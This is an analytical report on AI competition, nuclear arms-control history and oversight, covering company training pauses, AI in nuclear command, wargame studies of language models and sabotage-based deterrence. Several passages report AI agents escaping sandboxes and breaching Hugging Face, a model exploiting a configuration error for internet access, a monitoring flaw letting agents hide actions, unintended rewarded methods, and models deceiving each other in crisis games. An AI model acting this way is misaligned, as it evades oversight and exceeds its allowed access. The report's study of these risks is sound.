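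There is not enough evidence to blame the race between AI companies. The test in June was a safety measure, and the staff who let it continue may have felt pressure to finish it, or they may have misjudged an unfamiliar alarm. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI also found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for using methods it had not intended. A company without rivals could make the same mistake. But other companies also had weak containment. In the following weeks, Anthropic and Meta said that their models had also hacked real systems during testing.

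An outside inspector who knew of the June alarm would have had two weeks to demand a halt. That might have been enough, provided the inspector understood the danger better than OpenAI's own staff did.

### Can a company slow down alone?

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the automation of AI research. Two of the leading companies still slowed down within months.

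OpenAI stopped training its most advanced models for two weeks in August after finding security risks in its next model, Astra, according to Miranda (2026) in *OpenAI detiene el entrenamiento de sus modelos de IA más avanzados*. It paused again in September, when a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and resumed on 1 October. In between, it called off the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had failed safety and alignment tests, including honesty tests, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*.

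On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, revealed in an essay that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. According to a passage quoted by StanislavKrym (2026) in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, the reasons were better protection for the model's weights and better alignment, meaning how reliably the model does what its developer intends.

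These pauses disprove the simplest version of racing theory, in which nobody slows down unless everybody does. They fit better with the model by Armstrong and colleagues, in which a leader can take as much care over safety as its lead allows. Amodei wrote that American frontier companies were rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. A six-week pause would use up nearly half of a three-month lead, but only about 12% of a one-year lead.

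The companies also had selfish reasons to be careful. In the model, a disaster hurts everyone equally, whereas a small accident mostly hurts the company that causes it. After the Hugging Face breach, Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena, Axios reported. Fear of lawsuits can make a company fix its sandbox, but it gives much less protection against a catastrophe that would ruin the company and its rivals together.

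The pauses were also short. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, less than two months after holding back the previous version and days before Anthropic's stock market debut, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Outsiders have little evidence to judge whether OpenAI had fixed the problems or felt it could not wait any longer. METR and Redwood had found a flaw that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had repaired every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but neither group had verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

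Anthropic's delay is even harder to check. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a blog post critical of Anthropic, points out that nobody outside the company saw the original start date, and that the company released new models in September and November. The post accepts that there was some delay, because Anthropic had mentioned one in its share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. But rivals cannot see when the delay begins or ends, so they cannot safely match it.

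A broader criticism is that Anthropic is cautious within a race it helps to drive. Anthropic hopes to pull other companies towards better practices by competing with them, a strategy it calls a "race to the top". thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* argues that this competition also encourages them to build more powerful systems faster. A company that kept up costly precautions after a rival overtook it would be stronger evidence against the racing model, but none of the 2026 pauses is a clear case of this.

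The companies' own calls for limits have become more specific. The heads of the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace on 12 September, according to Berkowitz's *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026). On 30 November, OpenAI's founders proposed that laboratories should have to prove their safeguards before crossing each new capability threshold. Amodei suggested a compulsory wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a new model to develop the next one. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) noted that there were still no new laws eleven weeks after the September statements.

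AI companies have made some progress on verification. On 3 December, the companies that signed the White House accord agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). However, the companies will hire the auditors themselves, and no Chinese developer has signed the accord.

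The closeness of the race between countries supports opposite conclusions about whether they will cut safety. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, cites figures showing that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, two rivals who know they are this close will cut safety the most. Abiri argues that they have little to gain by it, because a lead that disappears within months is not worth the lasting loss of safety rules. This is good advice if the race goes on indefinitely, but it is less persuasive to a government that believes the first country to reach some threshold will keep its advantage for good.

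### Arming against the highest estimate

Suppose two countries have 100 missiles each, and each knows only that the other has between 50 and 200. A cautious planner prepares for 200, because too few missiles could mean losing a war, while too many only waste money. Both countries build up to 200. Each then notices the other's construction, raises its highest estimate to 400 and starts building again, though neither wanted more than equality. If inspectors had put each country's original total between 95 and 105, equally cautious planners would have added only five missiles each.

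American planners made this kind of mistake twice in the 1950s. At an air show near Moscow in 1955, Soviet bombers reportedly flew past more than once, so that foreign observers overcounted them. American intelligence predicted that the Soviet Union would have several hundred long-range bombers by the end of the decade, and Congress paid for more B-52s. Belief in a "bomber gap" began to fade in 1956, when American U-2 spy planes photographed Soviet airfields and found far fewer aircraft than expected. In 1960, the Soviet Union had fewer than 200 long-range bombers.

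A supposed missile gap followed. In October 1957 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union could have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959. By 1961 the United States had 40 and the Soviet Union had four, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues. Reconnaissance satellites, which had first returned film in August 1960, helped correct the estimate.

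The United States may have begun its missile build-up because it knew too little about Soviet missiles, but it continued for political reasons after its information improved. John F. Kennedy had promised in his 1960 presidential campaign to close the missile gap, and the Air Force wanted the missiles regardless. By 1965 the country had more than 1,000 intercontinental missiles.

In October 1961 an American official publicly described how large the American nuclear lead was, but this did not calm the Soviet Union. A year later Khrushchev was putting missiles in Cuba, and historians often give Soviet inferiority in long-range missiles as one of the reasons. The case seems to run against the expectation of Emery-Xu and colleagues that a state that knows it is far behind will be less inclined to race.

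Satellites made it possible to agree on limits. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union froze the number of their missile launchers and promised not to interfere with each other's satellites. But satellites could not show how many warheads each missile carried. If each missile has room for three warheads, 400 missiles may carry anywhere from 400 to 1,200. Inspectors could narrow that range once treaties began to allow inspections in the late 1980s. The end of New START's inspections has widened it again.

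*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) observes that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles. A satellite can photograph a data centre, but the picture does not show what the models inside can do. Even direct tests of a model are imprecise. Rival governments may therefore disagree about which of them is stronger, and both may enter a crisis expecting to win. A secret cyberattack would make this worse if one side did not know its systems were compromised.

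It is less certain that arms races lead to war, and the studies Emery-Xu and colleagues review have mixed results. Early work found that rapid arming and war tended to occur together. A 1997 study found that most arms races were associated with a higher chance of conflict, but that nuclear build-ups and races between bitter rivals were not. Deterrence may explain the nuclear exception. Worst-case planning has clearly produced larger arsenals, which would make a nuclear war more destructive, but there is weaker evidence that such planning makes nuclear war more likely.

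A country that is unsure how close its rival is to finishing a weapon may also be tempted to attack first. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite a model by the political scientists Muhammet Bas and Andrew Coe, in which the estimated time until a weapon is ready predicts preventive war better than the existence of a weapons programme does. Inspectors could remove the reason to attack by showing that a bomb was years away, but they could also create one by finding that it was weeks away.

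### A warning that did not arrive

On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a research rocket from the Norwegian island of Andøya to study the northern lights. Norway had notified Russia weeks earlier, but the message never reached the crews at Russia's early-warning radars. The rocket looked to them like a missile from an American submarine, so they raised the alarm. The alarm activated the briefcase through which a Russian president could authorise a nuclear strike, the first time this is known to have happened. Within minutes, officers could see that the rocket was heading away from Russia.

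Specialists disagree about how dangerous the incident was. Russia and the United States were on good terms, and a single missile would have been a strange way to start a war. But Russian officers had to consider that one explosion high in the atmosphere might blind their radars before a larger attack. The same radar picture would have been much harder to dismiss during a serious crisis.

Norway had given notice, but the notice got lost inside the Russian government. If a notice has to pass through five offices and each forwards it 98% of the time, about one notice in ten will get lost. An agreement to give warning therefore needs a named recipient who is on duty at all hours and can reach the people watching the screens. Neither the US nor China has publicly named one for their channel on AI incidents.

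Losing a notification system altogether would be worse than losing an occasional message. If a country launches 100 rockets a year and 98 notices arrive, radar crews in other countries have two unannounced launches to identify, but without notices they would have to identify all 100. In 2000 the United States and Russia agreed to open a joint centre in Moscow for sharing launch data, but it never began operating.

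### Learning from other people's accidents

Sharing a report of a failure at one nuclear plant can prevent an accident at another. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and misleading instruments led the operators to cut off emergency cooling water too soon, though they recovered in time. The lesson did not reach the operators of Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. When they faced a similar failure in March 1979, they made much the same mistake, and about half of the reactor's core melted.

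During tests at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania in 1983, Soviet specialists found that inserting the control rods, which should shut a reactor down, could briefly increase its power. They had not corrected the flaw by April 1986, and the operators at Chernobyl did not understand the danger. When the operators pressed the emergency shutdown button, the rods probably helped trigger the explosion.

The Soviet government was slow to warn its neighbours about the Chernobyl accident but fairly open about it afterwards. In August 1986 its scientists gave a detailed account to an international meeting at the IAEA in Vienna, putting most of the blame on the operators. The IAEA's safety advisers accepted much of this at first, but in 1992, after more information had come out, they put more of the blame on the reactor's design. By then, engineers were modifying the remaining reactors of that type to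 make them more stable and quicker to shut down.

In 1989 nuclear operators from East and West founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators. Its members send each other reports of accidents and near misses and visit each other's plants to look for weaknesses. They keep much of this confidential, which makes it easier to admit mistakes but harder for the public to see whether anyone corrects them.

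Sharing a safety lesson does not ensure that other countries act on it. In December 1999 a storm flooded part of the Blayais nuclear plant in France and knocked out safety equipment. France strengthened its flood defences, and reports of the flood circulated abroad. But the backup generators at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant were still vulnerable in March 2011, when a tsunami flooded the site and three reactors melted down.

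AI companies sometimes share such reports voluntarily. After the July breach, OpenAI gave METR and Redwood about 1,300 records of what its agents had done, including their reasoning, and Hugging Face published a technical account with samples of code. But Forlini noted that OpenAI did not disclose the exact instructions it had given the agents, which another laboratory might need to reproduce the problem. If laboratories with the same flaw don't tell each other about it, each may have its own accident before fixing it.

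### Would better rules prevent accidents anyway?

The American sociologist Charles Perrow doubted that oversight could prevent serious accidents in some industries. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), which he wrote after Three Mile Island, he argued that such accidents are unavoidable in systems where parts affect each other in ways designers did not foresee (complexity) and one failure leads to the next before anyone can step in (tight coupling). He thought nuclear power had both features and that society should abandon it.

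On this view, extra safety measures may add to the danger, because they give a system more parts that can fail. In 1966 a piece of metal came loose inside the Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit and blocked the coolant, and some of the fuel melted. Designers had added the piece late to make the reactor safer. A reactor at Chernobyl exploded during a safety test, and OpenAI's agents escaped during a safety evaluation.

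Other researchers have studied organisations that run hazardous systems with few accidents, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control centres. They credit training, backup systems and a habit of reporting small mistakes before they lead to large ones. Since 1976, American pilots and controllers have been able to report errors confidentially to the space agency NASA, and the regulator usually waives penalties for honest mistakes that are reported promptly. The rate of fatal airline accidents has fallen greatly since then, but engines, navigation and training also improved, so error reporting explains at most part of the decline.

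In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two views using the history of American nuclear weapons and found more support for Perrow's. Military units had reasons to hide near misses or describe them as proof that the safety system worked, so the military learned less from them than it could have. A duty to report would help only if people could admit mistakes without ruining their careers, or if inspectors could find the mistakes themselves.

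Reporting probably works best against failures that develop slowly or happen often. Showing that it prevents rare catastrophes is harder, because a few decades without one could be due to either safety or luck. The Hugging Face breach developed slowly at first. Two weeks passed between the June alarm and the main attack, which was plenty of time to stop the test. But once one agent had found a way to extract files from Hugging Face, hundreds were using it within hours.

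Rules can also make a system less tightly coupled, so that a failure takes longer to spread. OpenAI did this when it cut off internet access for its most advanced models in training. An agent that escapes its sandbox must get past another barrier before it can reach anyone else's computers. But a company may be reluctant to keep its agents offline for long if that slows its research while its rivals' agents stay connected.

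## How do the nuclear and AI gaps affect each other?

No treaty limits how nuclear-armed states use AI in the nuclear systems that warn leaders of an attack and carry their orders. Some strategists want to restrain AI by threatening to sabotage it, much as Israel and the United States attacked Iran's enrichment plants. Inspectors can also use AI to look for hidden nuclear work. There is good evidence that armed forces want AI in nuclear command and that it can help inspectors, but no comparable evidence that AI has already made nuclear war more likely or that threats of sabotage would hold back a country's AI programme.

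### Warning, advice and launch

AI could help detect an attack, advise leaders on how to respond, or order a launch, and the risks of each are different.

Detection is the hardest to test. Machine-learning software is trained on examples, but no nuclear missile attack has ever happened, so developers have to rely on simulations and test launches. The rarity of attacks also makes false alarms a problem. Suppose a system monitors 1,000 rocket launches a year and misclassifies one harmless launch in 10,000 as an attack. It would raise an alarm about once a decade, and every alarm so far would have been false.

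In September 1983, Soviet satellites falsely detected five American missiles, apparently because sunlight on clouds resembled rocket flames. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported a malfunction, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more missiles. Rendall and colleagues worry that AI might miss things like this that people grasp intuitively.

Keeping people in charge does not guarantee a better decision, because a crew under stress can misread accurate data. In 1988 the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The US Navy's investigation found that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly shown the plane climbing while members of the crew reported it descending. The Stanley Center, an American policy organisation, also cites the case, but it blames Aegis for identifying the airliner as a fighter.

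American commanders have said they want AI's advice. In October 2024 General Anthony Cotton, then head of US nuclear forces, said AI would improve decision-making but must never make the decisions. But leaders with only minutes to act may accept whatever the software recommends. Rendall and colleagues add that an enemy might manipulate the software, and that it may pick up human biases from its training data, though they accept that AI might also lead to more rational decisions. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025), an article in the Texas National Security Review, describes benefits in less dramatic work, such as planning and predicting when equipment will need maintenance.

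No nuclear-armed state is publicly known to let AI order a launch. The closest precedent is the Soviet "dead hand", a system from the 1980s for retaliating after an attack had killed the country's leaders. By most accounts, it was only partly automatic and still needed officers in a bunker to act. Rendall and colleagues suggest that automation might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground, because they might fear that a first strike would kill their leaders before they could respond. This is conjecture about future governments, but the Soviet Union built its system for much the same reason.

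### Who has promised human control?

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have endorsed human control over nuclear weapons in some form. The wording below comes from the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, which lists no pledge by Israel or North Korea.

| State | Wording | Occasion |
|---|---|---|
| United States | A human "in the loop" in all cases, for informing and executing the president's decisions | Report to the NPT conference, 2026 |
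| Russia | Human judgment plays "a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons" (unofficial translation) | Report to the NPT conference, 2026 |
| China | "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Joint statement with the United States, 2024 |
| Britain | "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times" | Defence AI strategy, 2022 |
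| France | Human control of "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use | Joint paper with the United States and Britain, 2022 |
| India | Decisions on nuclear weapons "will remain under human control" | Conference on Disarmament, 2026 |
| Pakistan | Supports "meaningful human control" over decisions on use | Statement to the UN |

*Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (Saltini and Pan, 2024) says that the US-Chinese statement echoes the American, British and French paper of 2022. However, the 2022 paper covers actions that inform a decision, which could include interpreting radar data, while the statement with China covers only the decision itself. A president who approved a launch because software had wrongly reported an attack would therefore still be complying with the statement.

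The key terms are also unsettled. Under a 2012 Pentagon definition, a human "in the loop" must select and authorise each target, while a human "on the loop" can stop an attack but does not have to approve it. Other governments have not agreed to these definitions. Russia opposes using the phrase "meaningful human control" in international agreements because the phrase has no clear legal definition. SIPRI's *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2025) found little clarity about the terms or individual countries' positions.

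No outsider can check whether any of these states is keeping its promise. Checking human control would reveal far more than counting covered warheads did under New START, because inspectors would need to see the software and procedures of a nuclear command system. A rival who saw them might learn how to disable the system, and the host could change the software after the inspectors left. The Texas National Security Review article therefore recommends self-imposed limits. These give rivals no proof of compliance, but they could still prevent accidents, since every government has good reason to avoid launching by mistake.

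### Votes at the UN and military AI summits

On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution demanding human control and oversight of nuclear command systems, including those that use AI. The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against, along with Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. The remaining nuclear-armed states abstained, according to RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026).

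Four governments that had promised human control therefore voted against a resolution demanding it. The resolution covers whole command and communications systems, which is broader than most of the pledges, so the votes don't mean that these governments plan to give up human control. RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, sees some value in the resolution as a basis for further talks. The resolution put the subject on the agenda of the Assembly's next session, according to the text published by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026).

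A broader resolution on military AI passed 167 to 5, with the United States and Russia again voting against it. The resolution led to three days of informal talks in Geneva in June 2026, the first on the subject under UN auspices, according to *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026).

Support from the major powers has also weakened at a separate series of summits on responsible military AI. The United States, Britain, France and Pakistan endorsed the 2024 summit's call for human control of nuclear weapons. At the next summit, in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of 85 countries signed the final declaration, and the United States and China did not.

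Talks on autonomous conventional weapons have gone slowly too. On 21 November 2026, parties to the UN convention on conventional weapons agreed to work towards an accord by 2028 but left open whether it would be binding. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reported that nearly 100 countries had wanted a binding treaty, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed one. América TeVé's *Naciones en la ONU sobre robots asesinos con IA acuerdan más diálogos* reported that a proposal by seven countries to start negotiating rules also failed.

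On 4 December, parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on nuclear-armed states to ensure human control of their weapons. All nine of those states had boycotted the meeting, according to WPXI's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*.

### Outside the command centre

Wan argues in *Weapons of Mass Destruction* that governments have focused too narrowly on AI in nuclear command. He is more worried about conventional attacks that affect nuclear forces. In June 2025 Ukrainian drones struck Russian airfields and, by his account, damaged more than 40 strategic bombers. Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons, but Wan thinks it might have escalated if it had seen the attack as a deliberate Western attempt to weaken its nuclear forces. A promise to keep humans in charge of nuclear launches would not have prevented such a misunderstanding.

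AI might also help one country find another's submarines and mobile missile launchers, which are meant to survive a first strike. Rendall and colleagues report disagreement about this. The political scientist James Fearon expects countermeasures to defeat such efforts. But even the fear of losing its weapons might make a government quicker to use them in a crisis.

The loss of nuclear oversight could make AI more dangerous. Without New START's inspections and data exchanges, American and Russian analysts have to infer more from satellite images and other intelligence. AI is an obvious tool for sorting through this material, but analysts also have fewer confirmed facts to check its conclusions against. Nobody has publicly traced a nuclear crisis to this combination, so the danger remains hypothetical.

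### Language models as wartime leaders

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera and colleagues had five language models run imaginary countries. In each game, eight copies of the same model each led a country for 14 turns. They chose from 27 actions, ranging from peace talks to a nuclear attack, and another model described the consequences. Each game began with an invasion, a cyberattack or no crisis.

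The researchers gave each action a score, such as 4 for military posturing and 60 for a nuclear attack. All five models escalated at least sometimes, even in games that began without a crisis. In those games, the average score for GPT-3.5 rose from about 10 to 26. Nuclear attacks were rare, and most came from a version of GPT-4 that had not been trained to follow instructions safely. One nuclear attack counts as much as 15 acts of posturing, so the averages depend heavily on the scoring.

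Those models are now obsolete. Kenneth Payne, a strategy scholar at King's College London, tested newer ones in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of opposing sides in a nuclear crisis. They tried to deceive each other and reasoned about what their opponents believed. None ever chose to give in or withdraw, though they sometimes reduced the violence. All-out nuclear attacks happened, but rarely. Threats more often made the other side escalate than comply.

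These results are weak evidence about real command systems. The models faced no consequences, and they were trained on texts that include war novels and strategic theory, where crises often get worse. Researchers wrote the scenarios and chose which actions to offer, and different instructions might have produced different behaviour. No president, general or ally was there to question a decision. No government is known to have given a commercial chatbot the role the models played in these games.

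*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared how 214 national security experts and language models responded to the same fictional US-Chinese crisis. The two groups broadly agreed but differed on particular actions, and the models' choices depended on their instructions. An aggressive move by a model may therefore be one that a person would also have made.

The studies are more relevant to using AI for advice than to giving it launch authority. An adviser that almost never suggests backing down would be a bad one, even if a human made every final decision. A military could test a model for this tendency before using it, but other governments would have no way of knowing whether the military had done so.

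### Threatening sabotage instead of signing a treaty

Without a treaty, a government might try to restrain a rival's AI by force. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) call one version of this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction.

Their argument concerns superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. A country that built it first might dominate all the others or lose control of the AI. Its rivals would see either outcome as a threat to their survival, so they would sabotage the project before it was finished. If every government expected this, none would try to race ahead. The three authors think the leading AI powers are already in this position.

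Sabotage could start with spying and secret interference, such as a hacker corrupting a training run. If this failed, a rival could openly attack a data centre's computers or power supply, and finally bomb the building. The paper recommends placing data centres away from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and using inspections to reduce the risk of attacking a harmless project.

A threat of sabotage must be very reliable to deter a government that expects superintelligence to be extremely valuable. Suppose an attempt to build it costs 1 unit and success is worth 100. If sabotage stops a fraction *q* of attempts, a government that cares only about the average result will try as long as 100(1 − *q*) is more than 1, so sabotage would have to stop more than 99% of attempts to deter it. A heavy punishment for trying would lower that figure, as would a fear of losing control of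 the AI.

Critics doubt that rivals could detect when to act. Training a dangerous model may look much like training a commercial one, and satellites may not detect a software breakthrough. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that deterrence has often worked without perfectly clear red lines, and that governments can clarify them by talking to each other. They also expect spies to learn a good deal about rival projects. That is plausible while AI companies have weak security, but the companies are trying to improve it.

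A country could also bury its data centres or spread its chips over many sites. The proposal's defenders can answer that this would be slow and expensive and would give rivals time to notice. A harder objection to answer is that the United States and China both have nuclear weapons, so an attack on a data centre might look like the start of a larger war, particularly if the same networks served the armed forces. Starting with covert sabotage reduces this risk, but a government whose computers keep failing may not know who is responsible or what will come next.

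### What the strikes on Iran suggest

The attacks on Iran are the closest recent example of attacking a technology instead of relying on inspections. They greatly reduced Iran's enrichment capacity, but they also ended inspections of its most dangerous uranium.

Attacking an AI programme could create a similar problem, because the attacker might no longer know where the existing models were. Bombs can destroy a data centre and slow the training of new models, but staff can copy a model's weights onto a few storage drives and take them elsewhere, which is easier than moving hundreds of kilograms of uranium. The attacker would then have reason to fear the worst and attack again. The second war in Iran began eight months after the first, though there is not enough evidence to say that the loss of inspections caused it.

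The MAIM proposal needs inspections to prevent mistaken attacks, but it also needs data centres to remain vulnerable to attack. These needs conflict because a government that told inspectors where its chips were would be giving its rivals a list of targets. Iran now cites this risk as a reason for withholding information about its uranium. Inspectors could limit their questions to what happens inside data centres that rivals have already located, but this would not help them find a secret one.

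The Stuxnet computer worm, an earlier attack on Iran that experts widely attribute to the United States and Israel, probably damaged about 1,000 centrifuges at Natanz around 2009. Iran replaced them and continued enriching uranium, and IAEA inspectors kept visiting. Covert sabotage may therefore preserve inspections better than bombing does, but Stuxnet delayed the programme for a much shorter time.

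Iran is an imperfect test of deterrence. Years of threats did not stop it from enriching uranium to 60%, though they may have discouraged it from building a weapon. Iran also had no nuclear weapons, whereas an American or Chinese leader considering an attack on the other country's data centres would face the risk of nuclear retaliation. That risk might prevent an attack, but it would also make threats to attack less believable.

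### How AI can help inspectors

AI can also strengthen nuclear oversight. Rendall and colleagues suggest that very advanced AI could help monitor arms control agreements, and the IAEA already uses simpler tools. Its surveillance software picks out moments when something changes in a camera's view, so staff do not have to watch weeks of footage of an empty room. The Agency and laboratories in its member states have also been developing machine-learning tools that recognise particular objects, such as the casks used to move spent fuel.

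The IAEA also buys commercial satellite images, such as those that showed the damage at Natanz. Analysts can study a few sites closely, while software could compare thousands of images and flag the sites that had changed, although a new roof or road may have an innocent purpose.

Trade data could help find another nuclear smuggling network like A. Q. Khan's. After governments exposed Khan's network, the IAEA set up a team to study nuclear trade, partly using information that companies volunteer about suspicious orders. AI could look for patterns across many more records, such as several small firms ordering different parts of the same machine.

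Most of the shipments the software flagged would still be innocent. Suppose 20 out of 100,000 shipments are secret nuclear purchases, and the software catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 1% of the harmless shipments. It will flag 18 real cases and about 1,000 harmless ones. Analysts can then check about 1,000 shipments instead of 100,000, but a flag alone is no basis for accusing a country, because fewer than 2% of the flagged shipments are secret nuclear purchases.

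AI also cannot replace access to the material. A satellite cannot see into the tunnels at Isfahan, and a cylinder of uranium enriched to 60% may look the same from outside as one enriched to 5%, so inspectors have to measure the contents or take a sample. Software cannot recreate footage that no camera recorded, so it cannot restore the continuity of knowledge that the IAEA has lost in Iran since June 2025.

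A government accused of cheating would also want to examine the evidence. It can ask for a uranium measurement to be repeated, but it may find it much harder to check why an AI model flagged a building as suspicious, especially if a rival country supplied the software. If the IAEA shared enough detail to settle the dispute, it might also show other governments how to avoid detection.

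## Which threat models treat weak oversight as a driver of catastrophe?

Many threat models of global catastrophe include weak oversight, but they differ on how much of the danger they attribute to it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom treats it as a central cause. He argues that some future invention may be almost certain to devastate civilisation unless policing and global governance become much stronger. In the philosopher Toby Ord's framework, weak oversight would be an amplifier, a condition that makes other dangers worse. In structural accounts, it is one of several background conditions that let an ordinary failure or rivalry grow into a disaster. Fixing weak oversight could remove most of the danger if it is the central cause, but only part if it amplifies a danger that comes from somewhere else.

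### Ord's risk factors

In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord made the idea of a risk factor more precise. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) restates it to include anything that reduces people's ability to respond to an existential risk. The lack of a hotline would count under that wording, even though it would not itself start a war. The opposite of a risk factor is a security factor, which makes catastrophe less likely.

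Ord measures a risk factor by comparing the total existential risk at the factor's present level with the total if the factor were at its best achievable level. If *X* is an existential catastrophe and *F* is the factor:

*contribution of F* = Pr(*X* | *F* at its present level) − Pr(*X* | *F* at its best level)

In the 80,000 Hours interview *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*, Ord imagined pressing a button that ruled out war between great powers for a century. He guessed that this would remove about a tenth of all existential risk, which he puts at one in six, so the reduction would be about 1.7 percentage points. Most of the benefit would come from better cooperation and from countries building fewer weapons.

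The imaginary button is important because it changes only one thing. Comparing dangerous periods with safe ones would not isolate that change. In Iran, such a comparison would treat some of the danger that ended inspections as a result of their absence.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the risk of existential catastrophe this century is 10%, and that the best achievable oversight would reduce it to 8%. Weak oversight then contributes two percentage points of the risk. If further losses of oversight would raise the risk to 13%, they would add another three points.

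These contributions cannot be added together. Suppose two of the ten points come from one route, in which an AI race leads a developer to skip safety tests and no inspector stops it. Either ending the race or sending inspectors would remove those two points, so the race and the lack of inspectors each contribute two points. Fixing both would still remove only two.

Adding contributions can also give too low a total. Suppose a false alarm would lead to nuclear war if either the hotline failed or the leaders distrusted what they heard on it, and both problems exist now. Fixing only one would not prevent the war, so the formula gives each a contribution of zero, even though fixing both would prevent it.

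Ord is wary of arguments that depend on two unlikely disasters happening together. If each has a one in 100 chance and they are unrelated, the chance of both is one in 10,000. This objection has less force against arguments that depend on weak oversight, because oversight is already weak. American and Russian inspectors, for example, have stopped visiting each other's bases.

Ord says a risk factor matters most when it raises one of the largest risks. He puts the existential risk over the next century at one in ten from unaligned AI (AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend) and about one in 1,000 from nuclear war. If weak oversight made each risk a tenth larger, it would add one percentage point through AI but only 0.01 through nuclear war. On these figures, the lack of AI oversight matters far more for humanity's survival than the end of New START, unless the end of the treaty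 also makes it harder to cooperate on AI.

All of this depends on one person's estimates. Ord says each could be too high or too low by a factor of three, which would not close a hundredfold gap. But someone who thinks AI is unlikely ever to escape human control would reject his one-in-ten estimate. Ord also warned that people could use the concept of a risk factor to justify almost any cause they already liked, since even better education might reduce existential risk. Calling weak oversight a risk factor means little without some estimate of how much it adds to the risk.

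### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls are white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not drawn one yet, and Bostrom attributes this mainly to luck. Nuclear bombs, for example, need plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make. He asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a bomb from glass, metal and a battery.

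Bostrom argues that the world is poorly prepared for a black ball because it is in what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. Governments have a limited ability to stop individuals and small groups from secretly doing things that nearly everyone opposes. States have a limited ability to solve problems that require them all to cooperate. And people's motives vary so much that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them.

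Bostrom hypothesises that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation "extremely likely" unless the world sufficiently leaves this condition, as quoted in *The vulnerable world hypothesis by Bostrom*. *Civilizational vulnerabilities* says he defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global economic output that lasts over a decade. Today, 15% would be more than 1.2 billion people.

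Bostrom describes four types of vulnerability. The nuclear and AI examples below include hypothetical ones.

| Type | What goes wrong | Nuclear example | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type-1 | Mass destruction becomes so easy that a few people who want it can cause it | A bomb made from household materials | A freely available model that lets a small group make a deadly pathogen |
| Type-2a | Powerful actors have an incentive to use a devastating weapon | A first strike that could destroy all the enemy's missiles | A state that attacks a rival because the rival's AI is about to give it a decisive advantage |
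| Type-2b | Many actors each gain by doing a little harm, and the harm adds up | Many states each build a small arsenal for their own safety | Many companies each cut safety work slightly to keep up |
| Type-0 | A technology has a hidden danger that someone triggers by accident | A bomb test that ignites the atmosphere, which physicists considered before 1945 and judged practically impossible | A developer that trains a system it cannot control without realising it |

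Real nuclear weapons come closest to type-2a, since only states have them and a state's leaders might believe that striking first is safer than waiting. Submarines and mobile launchers weaken that incentive because some would survive a first strike and could retaliate.

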